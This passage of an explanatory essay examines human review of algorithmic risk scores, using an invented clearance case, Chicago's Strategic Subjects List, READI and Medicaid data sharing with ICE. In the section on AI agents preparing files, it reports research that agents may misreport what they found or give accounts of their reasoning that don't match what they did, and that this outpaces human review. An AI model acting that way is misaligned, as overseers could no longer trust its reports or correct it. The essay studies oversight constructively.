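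That second problem could well arise here. The county says the score estimates how likely a child is to experience harm within two years. Removal from the home and further reports are only indirect signs of harm, and they depend partly on what officials and neighbours do. A screener could check every record in the file and still be unable to correct for this.

Having a person make the final decision on benefit eligibility may not prevent errors either. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines a Dutch city where software applies the written rules on welfare and caseworkers make the final decision. Eight participants from the city government, ombudsmen's offices and civil society groups identified possible hazards, including denied benefits and people being unable to contest a wrongful decision. They were mapping what could go wrong, so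 the study does not show how often caseworkers catch errors.

### Good information, noise and mercy

Access to more facts doesn't always lead to better decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish between useful information that the software lacks and noise, such as the defendant's manner or the judge's own tiredness. A reviewer improves on the score only if the useful information outweighs the noise.

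In a study of 62 bail judges by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, some judges did better than the algorithm they were overriding. These judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The weaker judges more often jailed people with an out-of-state address, which doesn't predict misconduct particularly well. Similarly, an adjudicator may override Pruitt's score because of the hospital bill or because she seemed nervous at an interview, and the agency would count both decisions as overrides in its statistics.

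People can also give a relevant fact too much weight. In a 2018 study described in the same review, Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges released defendants with a 75 per cent predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48 per cent risk. The judges seemed to rely too heavily on the current charge, so dangerous defendants arrested for something minor often went free. A model that the researchers trained to imitate the judges was better than the judges at reducing crime, presumably because it applied their approach more consistently.

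Mercy needs a different test because a merciful decision is not a prediction. When sentencing judges in Virginia departed from the score, defendants' age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient sentences, while black defendants received longer ones. A judge may have a good reason to spare young offenders, but no good reason to spare only those who are white. An agency could look for such unequal treatment by comparing who receives mercy among people with the same score and similar circumstances. To do this, clearance agencies would need to record adjudicators' reasons, since "approved with a warning" does not show why one debtor received a warning and another lost a job.

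### What an override rate can show

A low override rate can mean either that the scores are good or that nobody is checking them. Yet agencies often cite overrides as proof that reviewers are thinking for themselves, and some guidance that Green surveyed treats a reviewer who almost always agrees with the scores as equivalent to having no reviewer.

| | Good scores, careful reviewers | Poor scores, idle reviewers |
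|---|---|---|
| Wrong scores | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong scores that reviewers overturn | 18 | 4 |
| Correct scores that reviewers overturn | 2 | 16 |
| **Override rate** | **2%** | **2%** |
| Wrong scores left standing | 2 | 196 |

The idle reviewers in this example overturn one score in fifty at random. If their managers demanded more overrides, the reviewers could overturn one in ten at random. They would then overturn 20 of the 200 wrong scores, but also 80 correct ones.

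An agency can tell these situations apart by planting test cases. It mixes files with known errors, such as a debt that belongs to someone else, into the ordinary queue, along with files it knows to be correct. The careful reviewers would overturn about 90 per cent of the planted errors and the idle ones about 2 per cent. The agency needs the correct files because a reviewer who overturned every decision would also catch every error.

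With both figures, an agency can separate a reviewer's ability to spot errors from their willingness to act. Psychologists who study detection measure ability as

d′ = z(share of wrong scores overturned) − z(share of correct scores overturned)

where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A reviewer who cannot tell wrong scores from correct ones has a d′ of zero.

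| Invented reviewer | Wrong scores overturned | Correct scores overturned | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 50% | 2% | 2.1 |
| Ready to intervene | 85% | 15% | 2.1 |
| Nearly guessing | 10% | 8% | 0.1 |

A hesitant reviewer spots errors as well as one who is ready to intervene, but wants more evidence before acting. More training in spotting errors would probably not help this reviewer, who may instead fear the consequences of an override. A reviewer who is nearly guessing needs better information or reassignment to other work.

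Hesitating to overrule a score can also be sensible. If only 20 of 1,000 scores are wrong, the reviewer who is ready to intervene would catch 17 of them but also overturn 147 correct ones. In effect, a reviewer has a cut-off too, and where it should be set depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

The Allegheny fault had the same effect as planting errors to test reviewers, but it happened by accident. Deliberate testing has advantages because the agency knows the right answer in advance and can stop a test file before it affects a real person. However, the agency can't plant a kind of error that nobody has thought of. Planted errors also can't test mercy, because a merciful decision has no known right answer to compare it with. For those decisions, the agency could give the same file to several adjudicators separately and see how much their decisions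 differ.

### What a reviewer needs

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier work by Sterz and colleagues that sets four conditions for an effective reviewer. The reviewer must have the power to change the outcome, know enough to recognise a problem, be in a fit state to do the work, and want to do it properly. All four are necessary, so an analyst who knows that Pruitt's alert is wrong but has no authority to close it does not protect her.

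The analyst needs information beyond the score. With just the score of 62 and the two facts behind it, the analyst can only judge whether those facts seem to justify the number. The analyst needs the lender's record to discover that the debt belongs to someone else, and may need to telephone Pruitt to learn about the hospital bill.

Green cites studies in which explanations from the software made people trust its advice more, even when the advice was wrong. He considers it more promising to have reviewers write down a provisional decision before they see the software's suggestion, and experiments suggest this can help. It also takes longer, which an agency that introduced software to save time may be reluctant to accept.

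Faas and colleagues studied review under time pressure by asking small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's marking of student tests. The groups had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many participants tried to check everything, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline marks or the system's known weaknesses. This is a reasonable use of limited time, but it will miss faults where nobody expects them, so an agency would also want reviewers to check some cases at random. The workshops recorded how participants worked and felt, but did not test which approach caught the most errors.

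Fear of blame can defeat a reviewer who has everything else. Let p be the chance that Pruitt is a danger. If the adjudicator clears her and she leaks a secret, the adjudicator suffers a personal cost A. If the adjudicator suspends her needlessly, the personal cost is E. By the same reasoning that sets the agency's cut-offs, an adjudicator who thinks only of their own career will clear her when

**p < E / (A + E)**

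E is usually tiny, because nobody finds out that a suspended employee would have been harmless. If A is 99 and E is 1, the adjudicator will suspend anyone whose risk exceeds 1 per cent. The agency could make the right cut-off from the earlier example, 33 per cent, its official policy and see almost no change in who keeps their job.

Procedures can push reviewers in the same way. In Allegheny County, a screener needed approval to close a high-scoring case but not to investigate it. This may be right for a hotline, where a missed case can leave a child in danger. A clearance agency that required written reasons only for rejecting the software's suggestion would make it easier to agree, whether the suggestion was to help or to suspend. Requiring a short reason for either decision would remove that difference, but not reviewers' fear of blame.

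Some errors are invisible to anyone who reviews one file at a time. An analyst could handle every alert carefully and never learn that shift workers are four times as likely as office staff to be wrongly flagged. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, therefore recommend several layers of oversight. One person checks individual results as they appear, another looks for patterns across many results and can have the system redesigned, and a third enforces the rules. They also distinguish between reviewers who take over when software fails, reviewers who detect its errors, and reviewers who, together with the software, get better results than either could alone. The Wisconsin judges did not meet the last and most demanding standard, since they did no better with the score than without it.

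The framework is a proposal, and Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not yet fully understand what makes oversight effective. Its most useful feature for a clearance agency may be that it assigns the job of fixing a bad score to someone with the power to do so. Green goes further and would require agencies to show that a proposed form of review works before they adopt the software.

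### When an AI agent prepares the file

Most of this evidence concerns simple scores. The PSA adds up points for nine facts, and a judge can read all nine on the printout. An AI agent (software that carries out many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one) could search the databases, choose the relevant records, write the summary and recommend a decision. Such a system might produce the "package of evidence" that a DCSA official has described.

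The reviewer would then lose much of what helped the Allegheny screeners, who could compare the score with a telephone call and with records that the software had not selected. If an agent both chooses the records and draws the conclusion, the records will tend to agree with the conclusion even when both are wrong. For example, a file that left out Pruitt's hospital bill would not look incomplete.

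Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that checking the finished product is not enough because it misses some of the agent's mistakes. An agent may query a real database with the wrong details, misreport what it found, or give an account of its reasoning that does not match what it did. The reviewer could read the record of every step instead, but agents produce these records faster than people can study them. Users who must approve step after step also tend to stop paying attention, a problem known as *approval fatigue*.

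In the longer term, reviewers risk losing the skill they need. An adjudicator learns what a suspicious file looks like by working through hundreds of ordinary ones. One who has only approved an agent's summaries may not recognise a gap in them. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that if developers train the next version of the system on reviewers' approvals, careless approvals will reinforce its mistakes.

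This position paper draws much of its evidence from programmers and people using chatbots, so it doesn't show how quickly clearance adjudicators would lose their skills. AI agents could also improve review if they found facts that a tired analyst would miss.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses at important points, staff rotation and regular practice at working without the software. An agency could combine that practice with a trial like the one in Wisconsin, giving adjudicators the agent's package in a random half of cases and only the original records in the other half, with a few planted errors in both. Comparing the halves would show whether the package helped adjudicators find the hospital bill or stopped them from looking for it.

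## How lists made for help come to be used for enforcement

A careful reviewer can correct Joan Pruitt's score before a counsellor or an adjudicator acts on it, but usually cannot control who else looks at it later. *Function creep* is the gradual spread of data or a score to purposes other than the one it was made for, and it can happen without anybody deciding to change the purpose.

Suppose Pruitt's agency puts the 575 employees flagged by its score on a list for debt counselling. The money for counsellors never arrives, and managers are told only to "engage" with the people listed. A few months later somebody leaks a document, and the agency's investigators have a week to find out who. They can't interview 10,000 employees, but they can open the list, which is on a shared drive that managers use, so they start with the 575. After the next leak they do the same out of habit, even though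 the counselling policy is still in force and everyone involved would truthfully say that the list exists to help people.

The list will also seem to predict who breaks the rules. Suppose 4 per cent of the people on it and 4 per cent of everyone else have taken restricted papers home. If investigators check everyone on the list and one in ten of the others, they will catch 23 of the 575 people on the list and about 38 of the other 9,425. People on the list will then appear ten times as likely as their colleagues to have broken the rules, although the true rates are the same.

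Reusing a list can be justified. If there is evidence that the leaker sold the document to pay off a debt, a list of people in debt is a sensible place to look. But the employees on it gave up some privacy, or at least attracted some attention, on the understanding that they would get help, and so far they have been investigated but not helped.

### Chicago's Strategic Subjects List

In 2013 the Chicago Police Department began a pilot programme to prevent gun violence by identifying the people most at risk of it. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the programme's first year.

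The first version of the model, built at the Illinois Institute of Technology, estimated a person's risk of being murdered. It counted the people arrested with that person who were later murdered, and the murder victims one step further away, who had been arrested with someone arrested with that person. The model used arrests from the past five years, gave more weight to recent ones, and did not measure whether the person had ever hurt anyone.

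The department planned to list the 20 highest scorers in each of its 22 districts, plus anyone whose estimated risk was at least 500 times that of the general public. Headquarters staff then adjusted the selection using their own intelligence, so the 426 people on the list of 26 March 2013 were not simply the top scorers.

District commanders were supposed to answer for what they did about the list, but headquarters gave them no specific instructions and mainly suggested using the department's existing anti-gang programmes where possible. Saunders and colleagues interviewed commanders or their deputies in every district and watched 48 presentations at the meetings where commanders account for crime in their areas. Nobody mentioned the list in 33 of them. In nine, senior officers gave some guidance, including finding ways to detain people on the list for long periods instead of arresting them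 for minor offences.

Most districts told officers to visit the people listed, or to talk to them if they met by chance. One district came closer to offering support: its commander or a deputy visited people together with a charity that arranges services for former offenders, and warned them or their families of the danger. This district had fewer than 5 per cent of the people on the list, and the researchers could not find out whether any of them received a service.

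### The matched comparison

The department was unwilling to choose people for the list at random, so the researchers had to build a comparison group afterwards. The district quotas and the changes at headquarters had left some high scorers off the list, which made this possible. The researchers began with 17,754 people who had at least one link to a murder victim, and gave each a weight of

**p / (1 − p)**

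where p is the estimated chance that someone with that record would be on the list. A person with an even chance counts as one full person, and a person with a 10 per cent chance counts as a ninth of one. The weighted group closely resembled the people on the list in age, sex, race and arrests, and carried about as much statistical information as 273 people. Its average risk score was still lower, at 209 against 269, so the researchers adjusted for that separately.

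| Outcome over the following year | Ratio, list to comparison group | Could easily be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | Yes |
| Victim of a murder | 1.04 | Yes |
| Arrested for murder | 1.57 | Yes |
| Arrested for a shooting | 2.88 | No (p = 0.01) |
| Any of these | 1.18 | Yes |

Being on the list gave people no measurable protection. After the pilot began, the city had about four fewer murders a month, but the researchers found larger falls when they used any of the previous six months as the start date instead. The city was already becoming safer. Of the 405 people murdered in Chicago in the year after the list came out, three were on it.

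The increase in arrests for shootings is less certain than the ratio of 2.88 suggests. Nine people from the list were arrested for a shooting, compared with five from the matched group, and the published standard error implies a true ratio between about 1.2 and 6.7. The increase is also the only clear result among five outcomes, and testing more outcomes makes a chance finding more likely.

People on the list had more recorded contact with the police than the comparison group, but this did not account for the arrests. The department suggested that officers looked through the list for possible suspects after a shooting. Saunders and colleagues found this more plausible than the list having provoked people into shooting. Headquarters may also have used its intelligence to add people whom officers already suspected of violence. Those people might have been arrested more often anyway, and the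 matching could not correct for suspicions that were missing from the data.

If the department's explanation is right, within a year police were using a list of likely murder victims as a source of leads. Arresting people who shoot others protects the public, and the researchers acknowledge that the list may have improved justice by identifying more offenders. But police also paid closer attention to people who had never been arrested for a shooting, because of the people they had once been arrested with.

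### The police reply and the end of the list

The department said the findings were "no longer relevant". According to Fox News, it said the researchers had studied only the programme's first few months and had not evaluated the model itself, and that it was now using a fifth version more than three times as accurate. The model had changed a great deal, and the newer version also came with each person's risk factors to help officers choose a response. But the evaluation's main criticism was that commanders had no clear plan for helping anyone, a problem that greater accuracy would not solve.

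The department also said repeated evaluations had shown the model was very accurate. The City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) found that neither the department nor RAND had evaluated versions 2 to 5.

By July 2018, 399,412 people had a score. The model now covered everyone arrested at least once in the four years before the calculation, including people with no convictions. A gunshot victim with no arrests had no score, because the police gave identification numbers only to people they had arrested.

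Programmes with different aims used the same score. One used it to help choose people to visit and connect with social services. In another, police and prosecutors worked together to jail repeat offenders, and a commander could use the score as one of ten possible criteria. The visits also had a punitive side, because a person who had received one could face harsher charges if later arrested.

From March 2015, officers also mentioned the scores in arrest reports, which some outside agencies could read. The department sometimes sent scores to prosecutors. It also gave them to the county sheriff, whose programmes included voluntary classes in anger management and conflict resolution for people in custody, so some of the sharing served the original purpose.

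The scores were not updated from August 2016 until January 2019, so anyone who stayed out of trouble in those years kept their old score. The department shut the programme down on 1 November 2019, a month after its federal grant ran out. The inspector general then recommended that the department delete the scores from its databases and make sure that outside agencies could no longer see them.

### A similar prediction with a job attached

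READI Chicago, another programme in the city, offered men at high risk of gun violence an 18-month job, cognitive behavioural therapy and other support. *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of the programme with 2,456 men. An algorithm identified some of them by predicting who would be involved in gun violence, outreach workers referred others, and some came through jails and prisons.

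These methods identified people in great danger. For every 100 men in the control group, there were 11 shooting and homicide victimisations in 20 months. The offer did not significantly change the trial's main outcome, a combined measure of serious violence. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Rapid Employment and Development Initiative (READI)*, a review of the interim results, reports the same finding.

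The secondary results were more encouraging. Arrests for shootings and homicides, one part of the combined measure, fell by 65 per cent, although this could be chance after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested (p = 0.13). Among men referred by outreach workers, these arrests fell by 79 per cent and victimisations by 43 per cent, and both remained significant after the same adjustment. The improvement was concentrated among outreach referrals whom the algorithm also rated as high risk, so Bhatt and colleagues suggest that people and algorithms may choose participants better together. Outreach workers may have known who was ready to accept a job, which a risk score does not measure.

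Shootings are so costly that preventing a few can offset the cost of a large programme. NBER's *Combating Gun Violence with Job Opportunities and Therapy* estimates READI's benefits at 3.8 or 18.8 times its costs, depending on how broadly one counts the costs of crime. The gap between these estimates is a reason not to rely on either.

READI and the Strategic Subjects List made similar predictions about similar people, but one led to a job offer and the other to a police visit, so the prediction did not determine the consequence. However, the two programmes ran in different years and chose people differently, and READI had no clear effect on its main outcome, so nobody can say that jobs would have protected the 426. READI did have something specific to offer each man it identified, which Chicago's commanders mostly lacked.

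### A teenager's therapy notes

Information that people give to get care can reach enforcement agencies even when no score is involved. In 2020 Hannah Dreier reported in The Washington Post on a teenager from Honduras whom the US government held in a shelter for migrant children and required to see a therapist. He thought the sessions were confidential and talked about his past with a gang. Notes from the sessions reached Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), whose lawyers used them against him in immigration court.

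There is a reasonable argument for passing on some of what a child tells a therapist, because a shelter has to protect the other children and an immigration judge deciding whether to release someone may want to know about gang violence. But a warning to the shelter's staff would have protected the other children without giving ICE the notes. The argument about the judge is harder to answer, although children who know that a judge may read the notes will probably tell the therapist less. This was one boy's case, so it does not show how common the practice was.

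### Medicaid records and immigration enforcement

The government did decide to change the purpose of data from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Since at least 2013, ICE's policy had been not to use Medicaid data for immigration enforcement, and the government had told patients so. In June 2025 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency responsible for the programme, began giving ICE data for that purpose. A formal agreement followed in July. It gave ICE access to systems holding the records of more than 78 million people, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*.

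After a group of states sued, the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 12 August 2025) temporarily barred the use of their Medicaid data for immigration enforcement. Judge Vince Chhabria objected that the agencies had apparently not considered the effect on Medicaid, or whether ICE could manage with addresses alone, before reversing a promise that patients and hospitals relied on. He did not think sharing data for this purpose was unlawful in itself.

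The agencies then wrote down their reasons, and in November the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (2025) published a notice of the new policy. The government's case is stronger than the abrupt start suggests. Under a federal statute, agencies "shall" give the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, information on the identity and location of foreign nationals when the department properly requests it. Immigrants must generally report much of this information to the department anyway. ICE needs current addresses to find people, and it argued that those in the country unlawfully have little right to count on it not looking for them. Privacy law also has exceptions for law enforcement.

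Chhabria, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, largely accepted this in a second order on 29 December. He wrote that the agencies' documents were "hardly masterpieces" but were good enough for basic facts. The order let CMS share the immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number of people living in the country unlawfully. It barred CMS from sharing any other data from the states that had sued, including health records and any data on citizens and lawful permanent residents. If CMS could not separate the permitted data from the rest, it could not share them at all.

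That separation soon failed. NHPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026) describes two sets of data that CMS sent to ICE in January. One, on refugees in Minnesota, included US citizens. The other, sent on 7 January, covered millions of people, many of them in the country legally. ICE passed data to Palantir, a data analytics company whose software shows ICE agents the addresses of people they may be able to deport. Chhabria paused the sharing in late May after officials admitted it had gone too far. CMS then sent the larger file to ICE again by mistake, while trying to share data from states outside the lawsuit.

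ICE said it had deleted the second copy and had not used it for enforcement, and Palantir said it had purged the data. The mistakes may well have been honest. KFF's *Potential Implications of the New Medicaid Data Sharing Agreement* notes that, if CMS's data resemble those available to researchers, nobody can use them to identify people who are in the country unlawfully. If so, the judge had allowed a kind of sharing that CMS could not carry out with those data.

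The government meanwhile asked for data on a wider group, potentially every immigrant without permanent status. On 3 September 2026, Chhabria ruled that ICE could not have data on people with valid visas, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*. He was also sceptical about sharing data on people with temporary protection from deportation, including those who arrived as children, and told the two sides to work out an agreement covering people who are in the country lawfully but temporarily.

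The policy can do harm even where ICE receives only what the court allows. In a 2025 survey by KFF and the New York Times, conducted before the public notice, 51 per cent of immigrant adults were at least somewhat concerned that health officials or providers might share their information with immigration agencies. State officials told the court that people were leaving Medicaid and avoiding care out of fear. Those officials were on one side of a lawsuit, but their account fits surveys in which pilots reported avoiding care out of fear for their careers. Some of the people who stay away will be citizens whose data the order protects, such as the children of immigrants.

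### Early signs

These cases suggest several things an agency could check before its own list starts being used for enforcement. The suggestions are tentative, because nobody has compared lists that shifted to enforcement with lists that stayed in use for help, and some of the same signs may appear in both.

A list made for help can come to be used for enforcement when the agency counts contacts instead of the help people receive. Chicago could report how often its officers had recorded meeting people on the list, but the researchers could not find out whether any of those people had received a service. If Pruitt's agency reports that managers "engaged" with 575 employees but can't say how many spoke to a counsellor, the list has no working purpose, and another unit may soon start using it for enforcement.

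Wider access to a list is an earlier warning sign, because access usually widens before anyone misuses the list. Every sworn officer in Chicago could open the scores, whatever their job, and nobody monitored who did. ICE initially received far more Medicaid data than the addresses it mainly wanted. An agency can compare the people who open a list with the people who deliver the help. If most of those opening Pruitt's file work in investigations, the list is probably being used for enforcement, whatever the policy calls it.

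Staff may also come to disagree about what a score means and what it is for. Several Chicago officials, including a bureau chief, told the inspector general that the model existed only to choose people for the preventive visits, although written orders also applied it to prosecution and gang enforcement. One district commander guessed that about 95 per cent of the people with a score were gang members or associates, and an intelligence officer thought all of them were gang members. In the department's own data, the confirmed figure was 16.3 per cent. An officer who believes that everyone on a list is a gang member will treat it as a list of suspects, even without an order to do so. An overseer could check for such disagreement in an afternoon by asking ten users what the score is for.

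A later and more serious sign is that an agency can't account for every copy of its list. Senior police staff in Chicago assured the inspector general that no outside agency had the scores, when several did. After ICE deleted the Medicaid file, which CMS had sent twice, a wider search found that half a dozen users still had a copy of the January version. An ICE official told the court that the agency could not promise it had found every variation. An agency can't take back a list if it doesn't know where the copies are, even if privacy law or its own rules require it to.

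The Medicaid case also raises the question of who can cancel the promise. Patients had a published policy, but the agencies that wrote it could drop it, and Chhabria doubted that CMS could have kept its part of the policy if Homeland Security had objected. Pruitt's counsellor may sincerely promise confidentiality. Before she answers the call, she would do well to ask whether the next director could hand over the notes.

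## Whether a reviewer can tell which purpose a score serves

Joan Pruitt could also ask the analyst who checked her alert whether it will lead to help or to the loss of her clearance, but the analyst may not know, even after reading the whole file.

Suppose two agencies run the same software on similar staff. One uses alerts to prevent harm, and the other uses them to get rid of employees who have become a nuisance. Analysts at both agencies see identical screens showing a score of 62, an $18,000 debt and a missed shift, so neither analyst can tell from the screen how their agency uses alerts.

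### Why reading the file better does not help

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, makes this exact. Express the belief as odds, where even odds mean that both possibilities are equally likely. Then

**new odds that the programme is punitive = old odds × (chance of seeing this file if it is punitive ÷ chance of seeing it if it is protective)**

If both programmes would produce this file equally often, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same, so an analyst who starts at even odds will still be at even odds after studying the file for an hour.

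Training in reading scores doesn't change this. A skilled analyst might notice that the debt is to a hospital and that Pruitt missed her shift on the day of an operation, which would help the analyst judge her case and catch a wrong score. But the analyst would have noticed the same details at the other agency, so these details don't show which purpose the score serves.

The argument depends on the condition "equally often", which real programmes may not meet. If one agency sends analysts everyone who scores above 50 so a counsellor can call them, and the other sends only people above 80 so it can remove them, a 62 must have come from the first. An agency that wants to help resolve a debt is also somewhat more likely to use a form with a space for its cause. However, the analyst needs to know the cut-offs or how each agency designs its forms to use these clues, and Pruitt's file contains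 neither. A punitive agency also has a reason to copy the friendlier form, because frightened staff hide their problems.

An agency's description of its own programme often does not help a reviewer tell whether a score is used to protect people or to punish them. If an agency would be just as likely to publish a page about supporting its people in either case, the page is not evidence of which purpose the score serves.

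### Evidence from outside the file

The analyst needs facts that would probably differ between the two programmes. Seven are worth looking for.

| Evidence | Why it separates the purposes | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the score | Recipients can do only what their jobs allow. A counsellor can't revoke a clearance, and an investigator rarely arranges debt advice. | A security officer may be the only person able to stop an immediate danger. |
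| What happens by default | A busy office follows the default in most cases. | An urgent risk can justify suspending someone before asking questions. |
| Whether the person knows and may decline | People seldom need forcing to accept something that helps them. | A warning gives a suspected spy time to destroy evidence. |
| Where the cut-off sits | An agency that removes people at a low cut-off treats wrongful removals as cheap. | The harm it hopes to prevent may be enormous. |
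| How long the agency keeps the score | Once a problem is over, an old score does little to prevent harm but can still help build a case. | The person may need the record for an appeal. |
| Whether the person can return | An exclusion that lasts only as long as the risk needs a way back. | Some risks do not end. |
| What happened to earlier people | Outcomes show what the programme does, whatever its rules. | Earlier people may have posed different risks. |

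The cut-off is the easiest of these to misread. Suspending people at a 3 per cent chance of a serious problem may be reasonable if the problem is a plan to steal a weapon, but not if it is an unpaid credit card bill, so the analyst has to ask what the agency is trying to prevent.

Rules are weaker evidence than records because they are easy to write. A promise that staff may decline counselling means little if those who declined lost their access the following month. To fake good outcomes, a punitive agency would have to falsify its records or stop removing people, and stopping would make it much less punitive.

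The analyst should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a punitive programme is three times as likely as a protective one to send scores to the security office, and three times as likely to suspend people by default. If every security office suspends by default, the two facts together multiply the odds that a programme is punitive by three, not nine.

Pruitt may know some of these things better than the analyst does, such as whether anyone told her about the score and whether she felt free to refuse the call. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) objects that research on human oversight usually centres on the professional who uses the system. Ji would also ask whether the person subject to the decision, in this case Pruitt, can understand and question it.

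### Five earlier cases

Suppose a protective programme permanently removes 10 per cent of the people it flags, because some risks justify permanent removal, and a punitive one removes 60 per cent. Both figures are invented. The analyst starts by treating the two purposes as equally likely, then draws five past cases at random and finds that three of the people permanently lost their jobs.

Each removal is six times as likely under the punitive programme (0.6 ÷ 0.1). Each person who stayed is less than half as likely (0.4 ÷ 0.9, or 0.44). The three removals and two stays together multiply the odds by

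6 × 6 × 6 × 0.44 × 0.44 ≈ 43

The odds that the programme is punitive are now about 43 to 1, or a probability of about 98 per cent.

| Permanent removals in five cases | Chance if protective | Chance if punitive | Odds, starting from even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.0% | 1.0% | 58 to 1 protective |
| 1 | 32.8% | 7.7% | 4 to 1 protective |
| 2 | 7.3% | 23.0% | 3 to 1 punitive |
| 3 | 0.8% | 34.6% | 43 to 1 punitive |

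The result also depends on the starting odds. An analyst who started with good reason to think the programme ten times as likely to be protective as punitive would end at about 4 to 1 that it is punitive.

The calculation works only if the analyst draws the cases at random. A union lawyer could find three removals and two stays in either programme if it had flagged enough people, so five cases chosen to make that mixture leave the odds unchanged. The same is true of five satisfied employees chosen for an agency's brochure.

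Even a random sample misleads if the files it is drawn from are unrepresentative. Suppose the analyst has only complaint files, and that everyone who loses their job complains but only one in ten of the others does. Removals then make up 53 per cent of complaints about a large protective programme and 94 per cent of complaints about a punitive one. Three removals in five complaints is about ten times as likely under the protective programme as under the punitive one, because under a punitive programme two in five complaints would hardly ever come from people who had kept their jobs. An analyst who used the original formula would be wrongly confident that the programme was punitive.

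A riskier group causes a different mistake. If the five people had all made credible threats of violence, a protective programme might permanently remove 40 per cent of them. If the punitive programme still removed 60 per cent, three removals out of five would shift even odds only to 1.5 to 1 in favour of a punitive purpose. The analyst can reduce this problem by comparing people with similar records.

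### Cases that strain the argument

A programme can change after the analyst has examined it. Suppose five random cases include no removals, so the analyst is 98 per cent sure that the programme is protective, and everyone who runs it is sincere. If there is a one-in-five chance that a later director will make it punitive while the agency still holds Pruitt's score, the chance that she will be treated protectively throughout is only about 79 per cent. Interviewing the staff would not help, because sincere staff give the same answers whether or not their successors will change the programme. The analyst would learn more by checking how long the agency keeps the score and who can change the rules.

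The calculation handles mixed motives poorly because it allows only two kinds of programme, protective and punitive. Suppose a third kind, run partly to help staff and partly to get rid of them, removes 35 per cent of those it flags, and the analyst starts by thinking all three equally likely. After three removals in five cases, the chance that the programme is punitive is 65 per cent, the chance that it is mixed is 34 per cent, and the chance that it is protective is below 2 per cent. The analyst can be fairly sure that the programme is not purely protective, but much less sure whether it is punitive or mixed. For Pruitt, it may be more useful to know which restrictions remain after the risk has passed than how to classify the programme.

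A severe exclusion may also protect other people, as when an agency takes the gun from an armed guard who has threatened colleagues. The analyst can ask whether the exclusion covers only the dangerous part of the job and whether the guard can return to armed duty once the danger has passed. If the agency also bars the guard from desk work, it needs a further justification.

Finally, the analyst may discover the purpose but be unable to act on it. Gaube and colleagues define human oversight to cover risks from the context in which people use a system, as well as from its outputs, so it would cover a punitive purpose. But if the analyst's only power is to confirm that a debt is real, knowing that the agency will misuse the alert doesn't change the finding. The analyst could report the concern to someone with more authority. If there is no such person, careful checking may even make a punitive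 programme look more respectable.

### Intention, effects and expectation

So far the analyst has inferred a programme's purpose from its outcomes. People disagree about what "purpose" means, and what the analyst should look for depends on which meaning is used.

On one view, a score's purpose is what the people using it intend. This fits how we ordinarily assign blame, since a commander who suspends Pruitt out of spite does something worse than one who makes an honest mistake. The Pentagon's contract with OpenAI partly takes this approach. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company's AI system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons". The contract also prohibits "deliberate" tracking. An official who collected Americans' messages while monitoring foreigners could argue that the surveillance was accidental, and anyone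 enforcing the rule would need evidence of the official's state of mind. Courts have had to develop their own tests of motive.

A second approach is to judge purpose by effects, which are easier to document. But a reviewer who does this can mistake an incompetent programme for a malicious one. This approach also comes too late for the first people the programme flags, because their cases provide the evidence used to protect people flagged later.

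A third view is based on what the person could reasonably expect when they gave up the information. Its main statement is *contextual integrity*, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in a 2004 article and developed in her 2010 book *Privacy in Context*. Nissenbaum describes a flow of information using five elements: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared, such as in confidence or under a legal order. She considers a flow appropriate if these elements fit the norms of the setting the information came from.

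The theory applies differently to two facts in Pruitt's case. She agreed to credit checks when she applied for her clearance, so she could expect her lender to report to the agency, even if she dislikes the result. If she tells a counsellor in confidence that she is depressed and the counsellor tells an adjudicator, the counsellor has changed the terms on which she shared the information. That breaks the norm even if the adjudicator is kind and she keeps her job.

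For Nissenbaum, an agency cannot make an information flow acceptable just by announcing it in advance. Existing norms and announcements are only a starting point, and a new flow must also serve the aims and values of its setting at least as well as the old one did. Counselling works only if people speak freely, so a notice that adjudicators will read the notes makes the flow predictable but not appropriate. This argument is persuasive for counselling but less decisive for clearance, which has two aims, fair treatment of employees and protection of secrets, that people disagree about how to balance.

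The three views can conflict over a single decision. Suppose a commander wants to punish Pruitt and suspends her for thirty days, which happens to be as long as the risk lasts, under a rule she had read. The intention is punitive, but the effect is proportionate and she could have expected the suspension. Effects are probably the best basis for auditing a programme that has run for some time, and expectation the best for deciding whether to allow a transfer.

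### An AI model in the analyst's place

Suppose both agencies give an AI model the same file on Pruitt and the same instructions to summarise her reliability. A more capable model may read the file better than any analyst, but it can't tell the agencies apart either.

The agency can add a sentence stating that the summary is for a support programme. If every protective agency does this and 80 per cent of punitive ones do too, the sentence shifts the odds of a protective purpose only from even to 1.25 to 1. An instruction to "find grounds for revoking this clearance" would be stronger evidence that the agency wants to exclude her, though it would not show whether the exclusion went further than the risk required. If the agency gave the model access to past cases, the model's conclusions would be subject to the same selection problem as the analyst's.

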